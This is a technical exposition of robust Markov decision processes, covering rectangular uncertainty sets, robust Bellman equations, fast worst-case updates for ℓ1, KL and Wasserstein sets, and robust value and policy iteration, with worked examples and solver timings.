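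Under s-rectangularity, the adversary's problem for a fixed memoryless policy is an ordinary MDP. At each state $s$, the adversary chooses transition probabilities from $\mathcal P_s$, and its reward is the defender's loss. It can therefore find the worst transition probabilities by solving one small optimisation problem per state, repeated as the values change, instead of searching over whole models.

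The defender's problem splits up in the same way. The optimal worst-case values satisfy the robust Bellman equation

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(s)}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\ \sum_a \pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\,].$$

As in Shapley's algorithm, each state is a one-step game once the values on the right-hand side are fixed, and the minimax theorem applies to that game if $\mathcal P_s$ is convex. The theorem does not apply directly to the return of the whole process, which need not be concave in the policy or convex in $P$. Grand-Clément combines the one-step results into a saddle point for the whole process. If $\mathcal P_s$ has $d$ dimensions, the defender needs to mix at most $d+1$ actions in state $s$.

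For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary can minimise each action's term separately, and the equation becomes

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{P_{sa}\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\,].$$

The adversary's worst choice for each action no longer depends on how often the defender plays that action. The defender can therefore compute a worst-case value for each action and play the action with the largest, so it gains nothing by randomising. This argument does not require convexity.

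### An optimal policy with irrational probabilities

Even a small, convex, s-rectangular problem can have an awkward solution. In an example from Grand-Clément, the discount factor is 1/2 and the defender starts in a state with no reward until it moves to a second state, where it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Action $a_1$ moves it there with probability $p$, and $a_2$ does so with probability $1-p$. If the defender moves by using $a_2$, it also receives an immediate reward of 1. The adversary picks $p$ between 0 and 1.

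The second state is worth $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$. Let the policy play $a_1$ with probability $x$, and let $v$ be its value in the waiting state. If $p=1$, only $a_1$ works, and

$$v = x\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 2+(1-x)\cdot\tfrac12 v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{2x}{1+x}.$$

If $p=0$, only $a_2$ works, and

$$v=(1-x)\left(1+\tfrac12\cdot 2\right)+x\cdot\tfrac12 v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{4(1-x)}{2-x}.$$

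For any $x$, the value either rises or falls steadily as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, so the worst $p is either 0 or 1. As in the patrol game, the defender does best where the values at $p=0$ and $p=1$ are equal, which requires $x^2+2x-2=0$. The solution is $x=\sqrt3-1$, or about 0.73, and the worst-case return is 0.85.

The number $\sqrt3-1$ is irrational, although every number in the problem is rational. If a linear program with rational data has an optimal solution, it has a rational one, so no such program can have this policy as its only optimal solution. That rules out a direct equivalent of the linear program for ordinary MDPs. This matters little in practice, because the usual algorithms approximate the optimal policy anyway.

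### The objection that the adversary is worst everywhere at once

Rectangular sets are convenient because the adversary's choices are independent, but the main objection to them is that real uncertainties are related. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) gives the example of a model of a patient's health. Genetics and demographics influence how the patient moves between all the health states, so an error in one estimated probability should come with related errors in the others. A rectangular adversary can choose the worst plausible probabilities for each health state separately, even if no actual patient could have all of them.

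A simplified version of an example from Grand-Clément quantifies the loss. A process starts in state X or state Y with equal probability and ends after one step. The same unknown $p$, between 0 and 1, affects both states. In X, the defender earns 1 with probability $1-p$ and otherwise nothing. In Y, it can pass and earn 0, or accept a bet that wins 1 with probability $p$ and loses 1 otherwise.

If the adversary could choose $p$ separately for each state, it would choose 1 in X and 0 in Y. The defender would pass, and its worst-case return would be 0. When both states share the same $p$, the defender can accept the bet half the time and earn

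$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

on average, whatever $p$ is. The bet works as insurance, because it pays off when $p$ is high, which is when X pays nothing. A rectangular model misses this possibility.

One reply is to keep the set s-rectangular but limit how much the adversary can change at each state. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, study sets with a budget $\kappa$ that covers all the actions at a state together:

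$$\sum_a d_a(P_{sa},\hat P_{sa})\le\kappa ,$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimate and $d_a$ measures the distance from it. Suppose both actions at Start reach Good with an estimated probability of 0.8, and the adversary may lower these two probabilities by 0.4 in total. Against a policy that always plays the same action, it spends the whole budget on that action, and the return is 1.89. A coin toss between the actions limits the average reduction to 0.2 and earns 2.84. In the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains this one, the adversary could lower both probabilities by 0.4, and the coin toss would earn 1.89 as well.

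Ho and colleagues note that s-rectangular sets typically lead to better policies than (s,a)-rectangular ones, for instance when the designer estimates the set from data. But the budget in an s-rectangular set applies to each state separately, so the adversary can still use the full $\kappa$ at every state.

### Factor models and other limited links

Goyal and Grand-Clément propose linking the states through a small number of common factors. Each factor $w_i$ is a probability distribution over next states, and every transition is a mixture of factors with known weights:

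$$P(s,a,s')=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^i_{sa}\,w_i(s').$$

Under a condition called r-rectangularity, the adversary picks each factor from its own set, independently of the other factors. Changing one factor alters the transitions at every state where it has nonzero weight. Goyal and Grand-Clément prove that these problems have a saddle point and a deterministic, memoryless optimal policy, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding such a policy. In their experiments on two MDPs, the factor-model policy had a higher return than a policy based on an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the estimated transition probabilities.

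A later result weakens this reply considerably. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that the good properties of factor models depend on rewards not varying with the next state, an assumption that earlier papers often left unstated. Under that assumption, every memoryless policy has the same worst-case return over the factor set as over the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing it, so the links between states give the defender no extra protection.

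This happens because, when rewards do not depend on the next state, the adversary can do harm only by steering the process towards next states with low values. A next state has the same value wherever the process comes from, so the version of $w_i$ that minimises $\sum_{s'}w_i(s')v(s')$ is the worst one for every state that uses it. The adversary therefore never has to trade one state off against another. In the example with X and Y, the rewards depended on where the process moved, so the worst $p$ could differ between the two states. A designer can replace such rewards with their averages in an ordinary MDP, but generally not in a robust MDP, where the averages depend on the probabilities the adversary chooses.

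The gains that Goyal and Grand-Clément measured therefore probably reflect how much error each set allowed at individual states. A factor model can still be a sensible way to estimate that amount from data, but it does not prevent the adversary from choosing the worst case at every state at once.

Some other restrictions do help the defender, but they make the policy more complicated. In 2016, Shie Mannor and colleagues proposed k-rectangular sets, in which fixing the transition probabilities at some states leaves at most $k$ possibilities for the rest. The defender can learn from what it has seen, so the optimal policy may need memory. An algorithm can still find it by adding to the state a record of which transition probabilities have appeared. Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that this works only when the process has a fixed number of steps. A designer can also link an attacker's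 perturbations over time, for example by limiting how much they change between steps.

### Why dynamic programming almost requires rectangularity

Dynamic programming finds the adversary's worst choice of transition probabilities at each state separately. The result is a true worst case only if a single $P$ in the set combines all of those choices. Grand-Clément and colleagues formalise this requirement as simultaneous solvability. A set $\mathcal P$ satisfies it if, for any choice of linear costs on the transition probabilities at each state, one member of $\mathcal P$ minimises the cost at every state simultaneously. They prove that, for a closed set, this condition is necessary and sufficient for dynamic programming to give the right worst-case return for every memoryless policy, whatever the rewards, discount factor and starting distribution. A closed convex set satisfies the condition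 only if it is s-rectangular.

The last step of the proof is short when each state's set of possible transition probabilities has finitely many corners. Suppose we pick one corner at each state and choose costs for which that corner is the only minimiser. By simultaneous solvability, some $P$ in $\mathcal P$ minimises all these costs, so it must use every corner we picked. Thus $\mathcal P$ contains every combination of corners. Since $\mathcal P$ is convex, it also contains all the points between them, so it is a full product.

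Nonconvex sets can be exceptions, though not useful ones. For example, suppose two states have one unknown probability each, and the set contains the four corners of the unit square and its centre. This set is not rectangular, because it contains $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,0)$ but not $(0,\tfrac12)$. Dynamic programming still evaluates memoryless policies correctly, because removing the centre never changes the minimum of a linear cost.

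Grand-Clément also considers when one policy can be optimal for every starting distribution. With at least two states and two actions, a closed convex set guarantees that such a policy exists for all rewards and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular. The guarantee fails when X and Y share $p$, because a defender that is sure to start in Y should pass, while one that might start in X should sometimes bet.

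The inner problem is the main obstacle. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that whenever dynamic programming evaluates every memoryless policy correctly, it can also find the best one.

These theorems are about uncertainty sets that have to work for every choice of rewards, so a particular problem with linked states may still be easy to solve or approximate. A designer can apply the robust Bellman equation to a set that isn't rectangular. This has the same effect as enlarging the set to the smallest s-rectangular one that contains it, so the computed value never exceeds the true worst-case return. But it may be much too low. For X and Y it is 0, although the defender could have secured 1/4.

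## Solving the adversary's problem as a linear program

Under rectangularity, the adversary solves a small minimisation problem at each state every time the values change, so it is important to solve each one quickly.

Take a single action with $n$ possible next states, or successors. Let $z_i$ be the worth of landing in successor $i$, meaning the reward for the step plus the discounted value of that successor. Let $\hat p_i$ be its nominal probability, the one the designer estimated. An ℓ1 uncertainty set contains every probability vector $p$ with

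$$\sum_i |p_i-\hat p_i|\le\kappa ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the radius. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018), in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, give two reasons for the popularity of these sets: designers can easily build them from samples, and linear programs can find the worst probabilities in them.

Suppose the action has three successors worth 10, 6 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its nominal worth is 8.2. At a radius of 0.4, the adversary can move up to 0.2 of probability from one successor to another, because the sum counts both the loss and the gain. Moving 0.2 from the best successor to the worst does the most harm. The probabilities become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the action's worth falls to 6.2.

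If the defender also has a safe action worth 7, whose result the adversary cannot influence, the robust update picks the safe action, while an ordinary Bellman update picks the risky one. Each unit of radius lowers the risky action's value by 5, so the robust update switches to the safe action at a radius of $(8.2-7)/5=0.24$.

To write the adversary's problem as a linear program, we have to remove the absolute values. An auxiliary variable $l_i$ for each successor does this by bounding the change in its probability from both sides:

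$$\min_{p,\,l}\ \sum_i z_i p_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad -l_i\le p_i-\hat p_i\le l_i,\quad \sum_i l_i\le\kappa,\quad \sum_i p_i=1,\quad p_i\ge0 .$$

The adversary could set $l_i$ higher than the actual change, but that would only waste its budget.

### The dual program as a certificate

A feasible $p$ in this program is an attack, so its worth is an upper bound on the worst case. The defender needs a lower bound, and the dual program provides one. To derive it, give each constraint a multiplier: $a_i\ge0$ and $b_i\ge0$ for the upper and lower limits on $p_i-\hat p_i$, $\lambda\ge0$ for the budget, and $\mu$ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. The Lagrangian is

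$$\sum_i z_ip_i+\sum_i a_i(p_i-\hat p_i-l_i)+\sum_i b_i(\hat p_i-p_i-l_i)+\lambda\Big(\sum_i l_i-\kappa\Big)+\mu\Big(1-\sum_i p_i\Big).$$

Minimising over $l$ gives minus infinity unless $a_i+b_i=\lambda$ for every $i$, and minimising over $p\ge0$ gives minus infinity unless $\mu+b_i-a_i\le z_i$. Writing $c_i$ for $\mu+b_i-a_i$ leaves the dual program

$$\max_{c,\,\lambda,\,\mu}\ \sum_i\hat p_i c_i-\kappa\lambda\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i\le z_i,\quad |c_i-\mu|\le\lambda .$$

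Each $c_i$ is a reduced worth for successor $i$, and all the reduced worths must lie within $\lambda$ of a common centre $\mu$. One line of algebra confirms that any feasible choice bounds the damage. For every $p$ in the uncertainty set,

$$\sum_i z_ip_i\ \ge\ \sum_i c_ip_i\ =\ \sum_i c_i\hat p_i+\sum_i(c_i-\mu)(p_i-\hat p_i)\ \ge\ \sum_i c_i\hat p_i-\lambda\kappa .$$

The equality holds because $p$ and $\hat p$ both sum to 1, so subtracting $\mu$ changes nothing.

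The dual reduces to a search over one number. The least valuable successor has $c_i\le z_{\min}$, so no reduced worth can exceed $z_{\min}+2\lambda$. The best choice cuts every worth above this cap down to the cap and leaves the rest alone. Calling the cap $t$, the dual is

$$\max_{t\ge z_{\min}}\ \sum_i\hat p_i\min(z_i,t)-\frac{\kappa}{2}(t-z_{\min}) .$$

In the example, $t=10$ gives $8.2-0.2\times10=6.2$, which proves that no probabilities in the set make the action worth less than 6.2. Since the attack above achieves 6.2, both solutions are optimal, and anyone can check this without trusting the solver. The multiplier $\lambda=5$ is the loss per unit of radius that determined the radius at which the choice flips.

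A poor choice of cap still gives a valid guarantee. With $t=6$, the bound is 4.2, which is too pessimistic. But a solver that stops early on the adversary's side may return an attack weaker than the worst one, which would make the defender think the action is safer than it is.

The formula with the cap also shows a weakness of ℓ1 sets. As long as $\kappa/2$ is no larger than the probability of the best successor, the update subtracts $\kappa/2$ times the gap between the best and worst successors. The nominal probability of the worst successor affects the average but not this penalty. Unless the designer excludes it from the set, a disaster with a nominal probability of one in a million therefore adds the same penalty as a disaster with a probability of one in ten.

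### Sorting the successors and shifting probability

Neither the three-successor program nor any other program of this form needs a solver. Every $p$ in the set results from moving at most $\kappa/2$ of probability between successors, and moving one unit from $i$ to $j$ lowers the action's worth by $z_i-z_j$. The algorithm therefore sorts the successors by worth and moves probability to the least valuable one, which can hold all of it. It takes the probability from the most valuable successor that still has any, until it has moved $\kappa/2$ in total.

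At a radius of 1.6, the adversary may move 0.8 of the probability. It takes all 0.7 from the successor worth 10 and then 0.1 from the one worth 6, which leaves the action worth 0.6. The dual objective has the same value, $0.9\times6-0.8\times6=0.6$, when the cap is 6, the worth of the last successor the adversary takes from. Choosing the cap this way matches the greedy value in general, which proves that the greedy method is optimal.

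Sorting the $n$ successors takes about $n\log n$ steps, and the shifting takes at most $n$. Ho and colleagues point out that a general linear-programming solver's running time can grow with the cube of the number of states. For a thousand successors, $n\log_2 n$ is about ten thousand and $n^3$ is a billion. If rewards do not depend on the next state, every action's successors follow the same order, so one sort of all the states is enough for a whole sweep.

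*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) gives pseudocode for this method and for a variant that handles ℓ∞ sets. (The adversary in that paper maximises a cost, so it moves probability towards the higher values.) An ℓ∞ set limits the change in each probability to at most $\delta$, so the least valuable successor can receive only $\delta$ and any further probability has to go to other successors. The variant, which Bahram Behzadian, Marek Petrik and Chin Pang Ho published in 2021, starts with one pointer on the most valuable successor and another on the least valuable. It moves probability from the first successor to the second until one reaches its limit, advances that successor's pointer, and repeats until the pointers meet.

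Consider four successors worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and let $\delta=0.1$. The first transfer moves 0.1 of probability from the successor worth 4 to the one worth 1. Both probabilities have then changed by the limit $\delta$, so the second transfer moves 0.1 from the successor worth 3 to the one worth 2. The action's worth falls from 2.6 to 2.2. An ℓ1 adversary with the same total change of 0.4 would move 0.2 from the successor worth 4 to the one worth 1, reducing the action's worth to 2.0.

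### The homotopy method for unequal weights

A designer who knows some probabilities better than others can make those harder to change by giving them larger weights $w_i>0$ in the constraint $\sum_i w_i|p_i-\hat p_i|\le\kappa$. Greedy shifting from the top to the bottom can now fail, because moving one unit of probability from $i$ to $j$ uses $w_i+w_j$ of the budget. The adversary should choose the pair with the highest loss per unit of budget, $(z_i-z_j)/(w_i+w_j)$.

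If successor $i$ has already gained probability, moving some of it to successor $j$ brings $i$ back towards its nominal probability, which frees up budget. The loss per unit of budget is then $(z_i-z_j)/(w_j-w_i)$.

The homotopy method of Ho and colleagues begins with a budget of zero, where the adversary has to use the nominal probabilities, and follows the best response as the budget grows. Between breakpoints exactly one successor loses probability and exactly one gains it. One of their examples has successors worth 2.9, 0.9, 1.5 and 0, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 and weights 1, 1, 2 and 2. Following it to the end gives these steps:

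| Budget | Transfer | Loss per unit of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 from the successor worth 2.9 to the one worth 0.9 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 from the successor worth 0.9 to the one worth 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 to 1.8 | 0.3 from the successor worth 1.5 to the one worth 0 | 0.375 |
| 1.8 to 2.7 | 0.3 from the successor worth 0.9 to the one worth 0 | 0.30 |

Moving probability directly from 2.9 to 0 would cause a loss of 0.97 per unit of budget, slightly less than the first step causes, so the adversary keeps the probability at 0.9 until it has enough budget to move it further.

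Trying every pair takes about $n^2$ steps, and in the researchers' tests this plain version was no faster than a commercial solver. They speed it up by ruling out any successor as a destination if another is worth less and has an equal or smaller weight. With equal weights, only the least valuable successor remains, and the method reduces to the greedy one. With $C$ distinct weights, the running time is proportional to $Cn\log(Cn)$, which is roughly quadratic if all the weights differ.

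The homotopy method computes an action's worst-case value for every budget at once. For the action with three successors, this value falls by 5 per unit of budget up to a budget of 1.4, then by 3 per unit until it reaches zero at 1.8.

### One budget for all the actions at a state

These curves are useful for s-rectangular sets with one shared budget per state, where the defender may gain by randomising.

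Let the risky action from before be A, and let a second action, B, lead to successors worth 9 and 3 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. B has an expected value of 7.8, which the adversary can lower by 3 per unit of radius. With a shared budget of 0.4, the worst-case value is 6.2 for always playing A and 6.6 for always playing B.

By the minimax theorem, the best mixture has the same worst-case return as if the adversary divided its budget first and the defender then played the better action. Moving first, the adversary would lower both actions' returns to a common level $u$. This requires a budget of $(8.2-u)/5$ for A and $(7.8-u)/3$ for B, and these add up to 0.4 at $u=7.2$.

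If the defender plays A with probability $x$ and B with probability $1-x$, a unit of the adversary's budget does $5x$ of damage when spent on A and $3(1-x)$ when spent on B. These are equal at $x=3/8$, where the defender earns 7.2 however the adversary divides its budget. This mixture is better than the safe action, which earns 7. The safe action would be better if the adversary had a separate budget of 0.4 for each action. With a shared budget, it is better only when that budget exceeds about 0.51.

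With many actions and kinked curves, an algorithm can find $u$ by bisection. It guesses a level, adds up the budgets needed to bring every action down to it, and halves the interval depending on whether the total is within the adversary's budget. In the example, a level of 7.5 needs 0.24, so the adversary can go lower, but a level of 7 needs 0.51, which exceeds the budget. Because the curves consist of straight pieces, the search can stop once only one piece per action remains and solve for $u$ exactly. With equal weights and $A$ actions, the update takes time proportional to $nA\log(nA)$, regardless of the accuracy required.

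A solver can also find the policy and its guarantee together. Replacing the adversary's minimisation with its dual turns the max-min problem into a single maximisation:

$$\max_{\pi,\,c,\,\lambda,\,\mu}\ \sum_{a,i}\hat p_{ai}c_{ai}-\kappa\lambda\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_{ai}\le\pi_az_{ai},\quad |c_{ai}-\mu_a|\le\lambda,\quad\sum_a\pi_a=1,\quad\pi_a\ge0 .$$

This is still a linear program, because the worths $z_{ai}$ are fixed during an update. It is easy to give to commercial software, but Ho and colleagues (2026) consider this suitable mainly for small problems.

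Their 2026 method keeps the bisection over $u$ but finds each action's budget with what they call a projection, which computes the smallest distance from the nominal probabilities at which the action is worth at most $u$. For the risky action and $u=7$, this distance is 0.24, the radius at which the safe action became the better choice. The outer search works for any distance that is convex and is zero only at the nominal probabilities, so each new kind of set needs only its own projection routine. For weighted ℓ1 sets, the projection's dual again has a single variable, and its objective is piecewise linear, with at most $2n-3$ breakpoints. The algorithm finds and sorts these breakpoints, then checks them in order until the objective stops rising, which takes about $n\log n$ steps in total. This is faster than the homotopy method by a factor of about $n$ when all the weights differ.

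### KL-divergence and Wasserstein sets

Some designers measure the distance between $p$ and $\hat p$ by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/\hat p_i)$. The set then has a curved boundary and the inner problem is no longer a linear program, but it is still convex. Its worst-case probabilities have the form

$$p_i=\frac{\hat p_i e^{-\alpha z_i}}{\sum_j\hat p_j e^{-\alpha z_j}} ,$$

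where a larger $\alpha$ shifts more probability towards the less valuable successors. The search is therefore over one number. To find the smallest KL radius that brings an action down to $u$, Ho and colleagues maximise

$$-\alpha u-\log\sum_i\hat p_ie^{-\alpha z_i}$$

over $\alpha\ge0$ by bisection, with about $n$ steps per trial. Every $\alpha$ gives a valid lower bound on the radius the adversary needs, so stopping early is safe here too.

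A successor with nominal probability zero keeps probability zero under this formula, so a KL adversary can't exploit an event that never occurred in the data. An ℓ1 adversary can, if the designer lists the event among the successors. KL sets are therefore a poor choice when the defender worries about events too rare to have been observed.

A Wasserstein set measures how far probability has to travel. The designer specifies a distance $d_{ij}$ between successors, and moving one unit of probability from $i$ to $j$ costs $d_{ij}$. The inner problem is again a linear program, now with a variable for every pair of successors. With a price $\lambda$ on transport, the adversary sends the probability at $i$ to whichever $j$ has the lowest $z_j+\lambda d_{ij}$, so the dual is

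$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \sum_i\hat p_i\min_j(z_j+\lambda d_{ij})-\kappa\lambda .$$

Evaluating this for one $\lambda$ takes about $n^2$ steps. This approach suits problems where a small model error leads to a nearby state, such as a robot stopping a few centimetres from where it should.

Suppose the three successors, with values 10, 6 and 0, lie in that order on a line, one unit apart. Moving probability from 10 to 0 now lowers the expected value by 5 per unit of transport cost, while moving it from 6 to 0 lowers it by 6. The Wasserstein adversary therefore moves probability out of the middle successor first. The table compares what different adversaries must do to lower the risky action's value to 7.

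| Set | Radius needed | Probabilities of the successors worth 10, 6 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.24 | 0.58, 0.20, 0.22 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.12 | 0.58, 0.20, 0.22 |
| ℓ2 | 0.17 | 0.59, 0.18, 0.23 |
| KL | 0.061 | 0.56, 0.23, 0.21 |
| Wasserstein | 0.20 | 0.70, 0.00, 0.30 |

The radii are on different scales, so a smaller number does not mean a weaker adversary.

The ℓ2 set limits the Euclidean distance between $p$ and $\hat p$, and its worst-case values involve square roots. For example, the risky action is worth $8.2-\kappa\sqrt{152/3}$ until a probability reaches zero. Asadi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and an ℓ2 set, deciding whether the worst-case value reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with an integer. Whether that comparison can be done in polynomial time has been an open problem since 1976. This rarely matters to a designer, who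 can accept an answer correct to ten decimal places.

### Timings for a single update

The first comparisons with commercial software are now mainly of historical interest. In 2018, Ho and colleagues compared their C++ code with the solver Gurobi 7.5 on a desktop PC with a 3.4 GHz Intel i7-6700 processor. For one action and 50 to 400 states, the homotopy method was about 1,000 times faster than Gurobi with equal weights and about 100 times faster with unequal ones, and the advantage did not grow much with the number of states. For a shared budget, they tested 25 to 200 states with an equal number of actions. The advantage grew with problem size, and at 200 states their code was 1,500 times faster than Gurobi on an inventory problem and 49,000 times faster on random problems. Even so, a robust update took about ten times as long as an ordinary one. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov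 Decision Processes* (2020) reports speed-ups of up to four orders of magnitude over a leading solver.

The 2026 tests by Ho and colleagues used one thread of an AMD EPYC 7742 server processor and newer solvers: CPLEX 22.1.1, Gurobi 13.0 and MOSEK 11.1. These are median times in milliseconds for one update with a shared ℓ1 budget and ten actions:

| States | Projection method | Homotopy | CPLEX | Gurobi | MOSEK |
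|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 3.68 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 2.01 | 6.60 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 3.57 | 3.15 | 9.63 |

Across problem sizes up to 100 states and 100 actions, the projection method was 10 to 430 times faster than the three solvers for ℓ1 sets and 4 to 260 times faster for ℓ2 sets. For KL sets, it was 30 to 300 times faster than MOSEK, the only solver compared. These ratios are lower than the 2018 ones, but the hardware, solvers and problem sizes all differ. The 2026 comparison also favored the solvers, because the researchers gave them a version of the problem in which the adversary moves first, which has a structure they can exploit better.

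The projection method was up to 30 times faster than the homotopy method on the largest problems, but this lead may be due as much to the implementation as to the method. All the weights in these tests were equal, so the homotopy method's running time should grow only slightly faster than the number of states. In the table, it grows about tenfold or more when the number of states triples.

The choice of set also affects computation time. With 100 states, one projection took 3.4 microseconds for an ℓ1 set, 10.6 for an ℓ2 set and 51 for a KL set. MOSEK took about 5,200 microseconds for the KL projection.

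## Computing a whole robust policy, and how long it takes

A robust update at one state takes the values of the next states as given. To compute a whole policy, an algorithm must find values that the update leaves unchanged at every state.

In a small example, a machine is either working or broken. While it works, the defender can run it fast for a reward of 2 per step or slowly for 1.5. Running it slowly never breaks it, but running it fast breaks it with an estimated probability of 0.1, which the adversary may raise as high as 0.3. A broken machine gives no reward and starts working again with probability 1/2 per step. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a machine that starts out working, always running it slowly is worth 15. Always running it fast would be worth 17.19 if the estimate were right but is worth only 13.41 against the adversary, so the robust policy runs the machine slowly.

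### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration starts from any guess, applies the robust update at every state, and repeats with the new values. From a guess of zero, the value of the working machine rises to 2, then 3.3, then 4.47. After 44 rounds it is 14.86, within 1% of the answer.

To see why this always converges, write $Bv$ for the values that one round produces from $v$, and suppose two guesses $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $d$ at any state. For one action and one choice of transition probabilities, the discounted averages then differ by at most $\gamma d$. The adversary's minima cannot differ by more, because the probabilities that are worst under $w$ are also available under $v$ and give a result at most $\gamma d$ higher there. Swapping $v$ and $w$ gives the other direction, and the defender's maximum works the same way. So

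$$\|Bv-Bw\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|v-w\|_\infty ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest difference at any state. The true robust values $v^*$ satisfy $Bv^*=v^*$, so the error after $k$ rounds is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes 44 rounds at $\gamma=0.9$, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999.

Nobody knows $v^*$ while the algorithm runs, but the size of the last change bounds the remaining error:

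$$\|v_{k+1}-v^*\|_\infty\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\|v_{k+1}-v_k\|_\infty .$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, the error in the values is at most nine times the last change. If the values are within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the policy that looks best under them loses at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $18\epsilon$. If every update is off by at most $\delta$, this adds at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ to the final error.

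A defender can get a guarantee by starting from a low guess, such as zero when no reward is negative. The values then never fall from one round to the next, and the policy that the next update picks earns at least the current values in the worst case. After ten rounds, the value of the working machine is 9.96, and the update picks slow running. The defender can then rely on at least 9.96, though the true value of slow running is 15.

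### Robust policy iteration

The update selects slow running from the second round on, so most of the 44 rounds only refine the values of a policy that no longer changes. Robust policy iteration avoids this by computing the worst-case value of the current policy exactly, then switching to the best action at each state under those values. It stops when no switch improves the policy.

Evaluating a policy means solving the adversary's MDP, and policy iteration works for that too. The algorithm fixes the adversary's probabilities, solves a system of linear equations for the resulting values, picks the most harmful probabilities under those values, and repeats until nothing changes.

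Suppose the defender starts by always running the machine fast. With the estimated breakdown probability of 0.1, the equations give 17.19 for the working machine and 14.06 for the broken one. The broken machine is worth less, so the adversary raises the probability to 0.3, and the values fall to 13.41 and 10.98. The adversary has no better response, so the evaluation ends. Under these values, running slowly for one step is worth $1.5+0.9\times13.41=13.57$, so the defender switches to running slowly. The new policy is worth 15 from a working machine, and one step of fast running would now give 14.76, so the algorithm stops, having solved three small systems of equations.

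Each evaluation can take a long time when there are many states, and precision is wasted on a policy that the next step will discard. Partial policy iteration, from the 2020 paper of that name, stops the adversary's optimisation once the values are within a tolerance, and tightens the tolerance as the policy improves. If the tolerance shrinks faster than $\gamma^k$, the errors from stopping early shrink faster than the main error, and the method keeps at least the convergence rate of value iteration. The method saves time because an evaluation sweep needs the worst-case probabilities for only one action per state. With ten actions per state, a sweep takes about a tenth of the computation of a full update.

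Partial evaluation is also convenient for s-rectangular sets, where the defender may need to randomise. A state then has infinitely many possible mixtures of actions, so exact policy iteration may never finish. Ho and colleagues describe partial policy iteration as extending an earlier method from (s,a)-rectangular sets to s-rectangular ones, and note that it can use their faster projection updates.

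### Why the ordinary linear program becomes nonconvex

The linear program for an ordinary MDP finds the smallest values with $v(s)$ at least as high as every action's worth. The robust version asks for the smallest $v$ with

$$v(s)\ \ge\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\ \{\,r+\gamma\,p^\top v\,\}\qquad\text{for every action } a .$$

The robust values still solve this problem, but its feasible region is not convex. In a convex region, the midpoint of two allowed points is always allowed. Suppose a state $s$ gives no reward and the adversary decides whether it leads to X or Y, so that the constraint is $v(s)\ge0.9\min(v(X),v(Y))$. With $v(s)=0$, X and Y can have values of 10 and 0, or 0 and 10, but not the midpoint of 5 and 5, which would require $v(s)$ to be at least 4.5.

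Zhong and Ye (2026) show in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that reversing the inequality doesn't help. Requiring $v(s)$ to be at most the worst-case worth of one fixed action causes no difficulty, because linear-programming duality turns the adversary's minimum into linear constraints. But the defender chooses the action, so the constraint only has to hold for some action at each state. The feasible region is then a union of convex pieces, one for each combination of actions, and such a union need not be convex.

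Grand-Clément and Petrik got around this by adding an entropy term to the problem and changing variables. Their formulation is convex but only approximates the original problem, and Ho and colleagues point out that its coefficients are exponentially large. That left open whether an exact convex formulation of manageable size exists.

### Counting the rounds of policy iteration

The running time of a polynomial-time algorithm can depend on the number of digits in the rewards and probabilities. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations depends only on how many states, actions and constraints there are. Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor.

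Much of the proof carries over to the robust case. An action's gap is how far its worst-case value falls below the best action's, when the next states have their optimal robust values. Suppose the largest gap among the current policy's actions is $g$. Then the policy's value is at least $g$ below the optimum at the state where it takes the action with gap $g$, and at most $g/(1-\gamma)$ below the optimum at any state. Each round of policy iteration multiplies the largest shortfall by at most $\gamma$. Let $T_\gamma$ be the smallest integer $k\ge1$ with $\gamma^k<(1-\gamma)/2$, which is 29 at $\gamma=0.9$. After $T_\gamma$ rounds, the largest shortfall is less than $g/2$, so from then on the policy cannot use that action there.

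If there are $S$ states and $A$ state-action pairs in total, at most $A-S$ pairs can have a positive gap, because every state has at least one optimal action. The policy therefore changes at most $(A-S)T_\gamma$ times. The machine has two states and three pairs, so the bound is 29 changes, although one change was enough.

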